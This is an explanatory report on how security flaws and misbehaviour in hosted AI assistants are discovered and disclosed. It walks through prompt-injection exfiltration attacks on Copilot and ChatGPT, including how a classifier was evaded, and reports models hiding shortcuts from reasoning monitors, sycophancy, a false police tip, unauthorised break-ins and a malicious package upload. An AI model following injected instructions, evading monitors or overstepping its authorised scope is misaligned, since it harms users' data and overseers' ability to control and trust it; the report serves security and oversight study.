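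Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. EchoLeak took about four months to fix, a delay covered in The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. As far as Ravia's team knew, company administrators had no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak in the meantime.

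The confidential-email case needed no attacker. Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' sent and draft folders even when companies had labelled those emails confidential and set rules to keep automated tools away from them. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, dates the detection to 21 January 2026 and the first public report to 18 February. Windows Central's *Microsoft 365's buggy Copilot 'Chat' has been summarizing confidential emails* says the summarising went on for a month.

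### How an email could make Copilot leak

EchoLeak was a prompt-injection leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers a question by first searching the user's mailbox, files and chats, then giving the model the relevant material along with the question. A stranger can get text into that material by emailing an employee. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them while its input also contains the company's private documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

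Microsoft had several defenses in place, and Ravia's team got past each one. A classifier was supposed to block prompt injections before they reached the model. The team worded its instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier did not flag them. The team also wrote a long email covering many common workplace subjects so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it.

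The attacker also needed a way to get data out, since only employees can use a company's Copilot. A web address can contain data, and a server records every address that a browser requests from it. Copilot therefore removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing a link. If the link was the address of an image, the user didn't have to click it, because browsers load images automatically.

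The last barrier was a rule that let the browser load images only from an approved list of sites, many of them Microsoft's own. One approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, so it could pass the data to the attacker's server. The email could also instruct Copilot not to cite it as a source, leaving the user no sign of what had happened.

Each barrier was sensible but had a gap that Microsoft could close. Fixing those gaps stops the exploit, but the vulnerability remains because of an underlying design error that is harder to correct. Copilot gave the model text from outsiders together with the company's confidential data, and its answers could trigger requests to external servers.

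*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks on the same product, a year after EchoLeak, which is good evidence that the vulnerability remained. The same research team, by then called Cato AI Labs, found them. Each attack began with an unread email that got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, and the team concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). According to AIAIAI.FYI, the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The last route worked even though Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the code environment blocked outbound traffic.

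Varonis's two attacks on Copilot began with a link instead of an email, so the victim had to click once. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how such a link could expose emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. To find the other attack, CoSnitch, the firm's researchers kept asking Copilot why it had refused their requests, and its explanations helped them work out its defences. One part of CoSnitch looks a little like a backdoor, because a malicious web page that Copilot summarised could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory of the user, where they would survive a password change. But those instructions are text stored in one person's account, so Microsoft could delete them without changing the model, and no other customer's assistant would have them.

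OpenAI's response to prompt injection has focused on restricting how data can leave ChatGPT. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting for users who face higher risks, which limits the requests ChatGPT can make to outside servers. OpenAI states on its help pages that the setting does not stop prompt injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads.

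*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's web page preview. The preview ran each page in a restricted frame and intercepted its direct attempts to open new windows, but a second frame inside the page could still open a window free of the restrictions. In the desktop app, an attacker could use this to steal chats without the user clicking anything. A week before Check Point published, another firm, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same preview that let an attacker take over an account through a shared link.

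### The service that linked separate ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, an isolated environment that should have no contact with other customers' containers. But programs often need packages of ready-made code, and OpenAI delivered these through an internal service that the containers shared.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers belonging to different accounts could exchange metadata, or descriptive notes, through this service. One account could leave a message where another would find it, so OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a summary of Check Point's research, compares the service to a clipboard. The service only had to let containers read from it to deliver a package, but it mistakenly also let them write where other customers'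 containers could read.

The channel was useful to an attacker only if something in the victim's session also checked it and acted on what it found. Check Point called the flaw "coerced insider" because the attacker gets the victim's own assistant to carry out the attack. The attacker could then give the assistant tasks, which it would perform using any email, files and tools the victim had connected. None of this appeared in the visible conversation. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*, describes the result as a hijacking of the victim's session. OpenAI has since closed this attack path, according to TechRadar.

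Küchler and colleagues' architectural backdoor also passed one customer's data to another. That fault was in the model's calculations, where a program could trace every route the data might take. Tracing every route is much harder in a product like ChatGPT, which consists of many services built for different purposes.

Check Point Research had already found a leak in the same code environment. Its *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the environment but still allowed domain name lookups. A lookup requests the numerical address behind a name such as example.com, and it passes from server to server until it reaches one that has the answer. Anyone who owns a domain can therefore receive short messages hidden in the names that other computers look up.

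The firm demonstrated the leak with a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build from written instructions and files. This one acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's assessment. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT answered that it hadn't. The model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it didn't identify the lookups as a transfer.

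Check Point Research calls an assistant like this a "backdoored GPT". The hidden part is a set of written instructions, which OpenAI can read and remove, and the model's weights are the same ones everyone else uses. To users, the assistant would still look much like a backdoored model, because it gives normal answers while it leaks data.

### Counting who came first

Ten of the eleven cases have a clear first finder, and in nine of them it was an outsider. In the tenth, the hidden outbound channel, OpenAI confirmed when Check Point reported the problem that its own staff had already identified the underlying cause. This is known only because OpenAI told Check Point and Check Point published it. In some of the other nine cases, the provider may also have found the problem first without disclosing it.

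Check Point Research gives the date OpenAI finished fixing the flaw, but not when OpenAI found it. The company may have known for days or months while customers were exposed.

Larger counts exist, but they mostly cover flaws reported by outsiders. Microsoft, for example, paid $17 million to 344 researchers for 1,469 eligible reports in the year to June 2025 through its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Those figures cover all its products, not only its AI assistants, and exclude flaws found by its own staff.

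Public registers can also miss leaks in hosted assistants. The main one, CVE, gives each published vulnerability a number. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists the number for SearchLeak, and CoSnitch has one too. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued numbers for critical flaws in its hosted services even when customers don't need to install a fix. Other providers can fix a hosted product without creating an entry, and Check Point Research gives no number for the hidden channel in ChatGPT. Incident databases such as the OECD's rely largely on news reports, so they count incidents that somebody has already made public.

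Publications also count flaws differently. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven "vulnerabilities and attack techniques" in ChatGPT, which one register might record as seven entries and another as one. The three ReLeak attacks could count as three flaws or as three exploits of a single flaw.

The closest thing to a count of flaws found by both employees and outsiders comes from web browsers, because the makers of Chrome and Firefox publish security advisories that include flaws their own employees found. In a 2013 study, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined three years of these advisories. Outsiders who received bounties had found 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Employees and unpaid outsiders found the rest, so the full share for outsiders was higher. Anyone can read most of these browsers' code, which should make outsiders more successful with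 browsers than with ChatGPT, although people can also notice an assistant's flaws in ordinary conversation, without seeing any code.

### Why outsiders look more successful than they are

Outsiders usually publish the flaws they find, while providers can fix theirs quietly. This can badly distort the public record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders find 100 flaws in a provider's products and publish 90 of them, while the provider finds another 900 and publishes 9. Judging by the public record, outsiders found 91% of the flaws, when they actually found 10%.

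The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

public odds = true odds × (outsiders' publication rate ÷ provider's publication rate)

In the example, the true odds that an outsider found a given flaw are 1 to 9. Outsiders are 90 times as likely as the provider to publish what they find, so the odds among published findings are 90 to 9, or 10 to 1. If the provider published 10% of its findings instead of 1%, outsiders would account for half of the published findings. If it published half of its findings, their share would fall to about 17%.

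Outsiders were first in nine of the ten cases with a clear first finder. The same rule can be applied in reverse to estimate the true share of leaks that outsiders found first. That share would be about 90% if outsiders and providers were equally likely to publish, but about 9% if outsiders were 90 times as likely to publish. Ten well-publicised cases are not a random sample, and nobody outside the providers knows the publication rates, so the record is compatible with almost any share.

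Security firms also have a commercial reason to publish. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending protective software that Aim Labs had developed. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* uses the hidden outbound channel to argue that AI needs "an independent security layer on top", which is the kind of product Check Point sells. Memorable names like EchoLeak and ZombieAgent help spread the news. The flaws were real, since Microsoft and OpenAI fixed them, but this publicity affects which flaws the public hears about. It is also a reason to be cautious about claims that an attack is the first of its kind or that every AI product is at risk.

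Providers could settle much of the question of who finds flaws first with figures they already hold, because they check whether their staff already know about each flaw an outsider reports. A provider's team can miss most of what outsiders report and still find most of the known flaws first. Suppose a provider has found 200 flaws in a released product, and outsiders then report 50, of which the provider already knew 10. The other 40 are 80% of the outside reports but only 17% of the 240 flaws that anyone has found.

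The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. The provider knew of about a fifth of the flaws that outsiders reported. If those were a fair sample, it knows of about a fifth of all the flaws, so the total is around 1,000 and about 760 are still undiscovered. This assumes the two groups search independently, but people tend to look in the same places, as Check Point and Parameter Labs did with ChatGPT's preview. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

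### Where reports get lost

A flaw found by an outsider may still not reach anyone who can fix it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belong to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public bodies that coordinate software security, and incident databases.

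Many AI researchers did not know that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had reporting systems. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses people further. Longpre and colleagues think this contributes to a habit of posting jailbreaks on social media.

Someone who finds the right form may discover that the flaw is out of scope. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its main vulnerability programme. Forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, 9 allow public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, which an ordinary user is more likely to come across than a bug bounty, offers none of the three.

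A report can reach the company but lack the details its engineers need. Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version of the model the person used, how the person accessed it, and from where. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Only two of the reporting systems have a field for whether the flaw is already public, which affects how urgently a team should act.

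A customer of the imaginary support assistant would run into most of these problems. Suppose they notice that the assistant tries to send conversations to a strange address when a certain file path appears. They could report this to the software company that runs the assistant, but they may not know which provider supplies the model or which version it is. The software company might assume the leak came from prompt injection and change a filter. If the cause was poisoned training data, the firm that trained the model and every other provider that runs the same weights would also need to know.

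Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each company they want to tell. Sending the evidence can also be legally risky. For example, if a model has produced sexual images of children, possessing or submitting them may be a crime, and few of the forms give guidance on this.

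Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that replaces the separate forms with one. The form has six required questions, and the person reporting can send the completed form to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The team tested early versions with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### What the law makes providers disclose

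No law in force in 2026 requires a provider to publish every flaw it finds in a hosted assistant. The main duties begin when someone is harmed or an attacker uses the flaw.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that controls personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A provider that only handles data on behalf of a business must inform that business, which is then responsible for these notifications. The exposure of ChatGPT users' details in 2023 was a breach under the GDPR. A flaw that could have leaked data generally doesn't count as a breach if no leak is known to have happened.

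Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents in high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary office assistant does not normally count as high-risk. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents are events such as a death, major property damage, or a violation of fundamental rights, so a leak would have to cause considerable harm to qualify.

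California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Tampering with a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a planted backdoor that copied people's emails would probably not count.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to security flaws. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. OpenAI fixed the Lockdown Mode bypass in its desktop app a week after that date, but the duty would not have applied if OpenAI knew of no attack using the flaw. The warnings also go to the authorities rather than the public.

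From December 2027, the act will require companies to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, regardless of who found them. This could make the public record much less one-sided for installed apps. Browser-only services mostly fall outside the act, so the record for many hosted assistants may change little.

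## What providers' own testing has missed and caught

A provider can test a model on a million prompts before release and still have almost no chance of meeting a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 100 million prompts that people send. The chance that a million randomly chosen prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 1%.

After release, users might send the model a billion prompts a day, and about ten of those would contain the trigger. The same calculation works for other frequencies:

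| Frequency of the trigger | Chance that a million test prompts include it | Occurrences in a billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If a million random prompts set off no backdoor, a tester can be 95% confident only that any trigger appears in fewer than about one in 330,000 prompts. A trigger just under that limit would still come up about 3,000 times a day after release. The provider would need about 300 million test prompts to have a 95% chance of hitting the one-in-100-million trigger.

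Real testers concentrate on subjects they consider risky rather than choosing prompts at random. This helps if the trigger belongs to one of those subjects, but otherwise lowers their chances of finding it. The file path that sets off the imaginary support assistant may exist only on one company's computers, so no test team would type it. If an attacker uses a secret trigger, such as a digital signature, ordinary users won't type it either.

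Users can also trigger a backdoor without noticing. The ten users a day who set off the support assistant's backdoor would each get a normal answer while their conversation leaked. If one in a thousand of them spotted the leak and reported it clearly, the provider would wait about 100 days on average for a useful report, which would arrive among many complaints about other things.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of a fault that their tests missed. These accounts show how testing fails, though neither fault was a backdoor or any other kind of security flaw.

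### An update that test users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also included other changes, such as to the handling of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

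The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the fault.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. The test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

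By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had recognised the fault from early usage and user feedback. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This speed is little evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice a backdoor, because backdoors, unlike flattery, by definition don't show up in ordinary conversations.

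### Three bugs in the serving software

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers although nobody had changed their weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software that serves the models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

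A separate misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally made models choose absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

The remaining bug was in the compiler for one type of chip. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software chooses among the most probable ones. On this chip, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those tokens. The compiler bug sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround that also happened to mask the compiler bug. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of the missing tokens, and the compiler bug began to affect answers.

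This bug resembled a backdoor in that it depended on a condition no user could see or control. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Switching on debugging tools could also change the result, which made the bug very hard to study.

Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline. A benchmark might miss the routing error in its early weeks because the effect on the score would be small. Suppose a model normally answers 85% of test questions correctly, and every misrouted request produces a wrong answer. An error that affects 0.8% of requests would then lower the score by about 0.7 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. The test would need about 22,000 questions, run before and after the error appeared, for the drop to reach two standard errors. The real effect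 was probably even smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change made that day.

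Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis too. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't easily look up the failed requests and reproduce them. Users were the first to notice the symptoms. The company's engineers then found the causes, and the last fixes reached its own platforms in mid-September.

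### Faults that providers found themselves

Providers rarely publish what they catch before release, which is one reason more of the publicly known findings come from outsiders. OpenAI made an exception in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

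Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Internal testing clearly worked in this case. Unlike with GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI had tests for these faults, and this time it cancelled the launch because of the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

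Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Google found that in one of its own training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of cheats also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of cheating stayed about the same,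 which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google sells. But it matters for backdoors because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to notice an unexpected payload. Syros and colleagues built backdoored coding agents whose reasoning mentioned the trigger before the agents acted on it. A similar training mistake could remove that warning, and a provider that relied on it might never notice that it was gone.

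### Faults found months late

In other cases, a provider's staff found the fault first but took a long time to do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee requirement for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and does not attribute any of this behaviour to a hidden trigger.

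On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene. The model was working through an automated exercise in which it invented tasks for random web pages and carried them out, and one of the pages was about the murder. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

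Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. They then found it in their own records, marked as spam. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

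A more serious set of faults took even longer to find. Anthropic regularly gives its models hacking exercises in which they have to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. In four cases, Claude broke into real systems. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it.

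Anthropic disclosed three of the break-ins on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests. Axios reported that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. The search had missed some relevant transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files when it released the finished model in February.

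John Strand, who owns a security company, called this after-the-fact detection "negligent" in remarks quoted by CPO Magazine. He pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly discovered the break-ins only after a similar incident at OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's staff found the faults before any outsider reported them, but only because they had learned what to look for from the OpenAI incident.

### What providers say about sabotage

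All these faults were accidental. Providers' statements about deliberate tampering are more cautious. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk covered only harm caused largely by a model's own actions. It excluded threats in which people's intentional actions play a central role, so it would not have covered an employee planting a backdoor. Anthropic did address poisoned data and deliberate sabotage of training in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and conceded that it could not definitively rule them out.

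Much of Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon concerns misuse (such as help with weapons or cyberattacks) and loss of control over the model. A backdoor planted by a supplier or an employee doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the user may be innocent and the model may behave as intended in every test Google thinks to run.

A provider that admits it might miss a backdoor is more candid than one that claims its model is safe, but the admission doesn't show how often it would miss one. The provider could measure this with an auditing game, in which staff run the normal release tests on a mix of backdoored and clean copies of its model without knowing which are which.

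### Why internal teams miss faults

The providers' accounts suggest several reasons why faults get past internal teams, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Rarity is the most general reason that tests miss a behaviour. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six runs out of roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. An audit of 1,000 such runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six. But the rate depends heavily on the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking exercises with Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the exercises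 and some of the models differed. Even so, 43 runs under conditions that bring out a behaviour can clearly be more informative than thousands under ordinary ones.

Test teams also look mainly for faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. It had never set its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. It has since added one, and thinks that other gaps probably remain. The same weakness would help a backdoor go unnoticed, since poisoned models in the earlier experiments kept nearly the same benchmark scores as clean ones. Similarly, the usual tests missed ChatGPT's memorised text because alignment had hidden it.

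Teams that test a model separately from the product will miss faults in the rest of the product. Examining Claude's weights could not have revealed the three serving bugs, or the missing filters that left Anthropic's contractor chats unprotected for eleven months. Since the serving bugs, Anthropic has committed to testing quality continuously on its live systems. Testing one part of a safeguard has similar limits. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company corrected a passage to clarify that red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

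Privacy rules also limit what providers can see of their users' conversations. With the serving bugs, these rules only caused delay, because many users complained about bad answers. The rules could matter more for a backdoor that leaks confidential documents. Companies that handle such documents are likely to be the least willing to share their conversations as feedback, so the leak could occur mostly in conversations that the provider's engineers are least able to inspect.

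There is less evidence for release pressure. OpenAI says it released the GPT-4o update because users who had tried the model responded well, and does not blame a deadline. But its procedures made it easier to launch than to wait, because its tests for faults such as deception and hallucination mainly tracked progress and did not directly block a release. OpenAI later promised to treat such faults as grounds for stopping a release, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise.

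The effect of haste is better documented in Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins. The company wanted to disclose them quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed the batch that contained the January case. Anthropic's first public account also said that Claude had apparently believed the real targets were part of a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that explanation as too strong, after further analysis showed that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real.

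### What a provider can do that outsiders can't

A provider can search records that nobody else has. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else of similar severity. It worked because internet access leaves recognisable traces. Such a search would be much less useful against a backdoor that adds subtle security holes to code, unless someone already knew what those holes looked like.

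Anthropic also reran its models from chosen points in the transcripts after changing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same technique could help isolate a trigger, because an investigator can remove one detail at a time and see when the payload disappears. An outsider can try this with ordinary prompts, but usually can't restore the exact state of somebody else's conversation, including the hidden reasoning.

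Only the developer can compare a fault with the model's full training history. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its production models and training data and found no single cause, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem. A similar investigation might trace a fault caused by planted data to the documents responsible, provided the company running the model had trained it or could get help from the company that did.

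A provider can correct a fault for every customer at once, as OpenAI did by restoring the earlier GPT-4o. It can also stop a model in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the classifier responds to what the model does, it could limit the damage from some backdoors even if nobody has identified the trigger.

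Anthropic tested several such monitors on the break-ins it had already found. The new live monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour. Another set looks for sabotage and recklessness by reading a model's reasoning afterwards. It caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.
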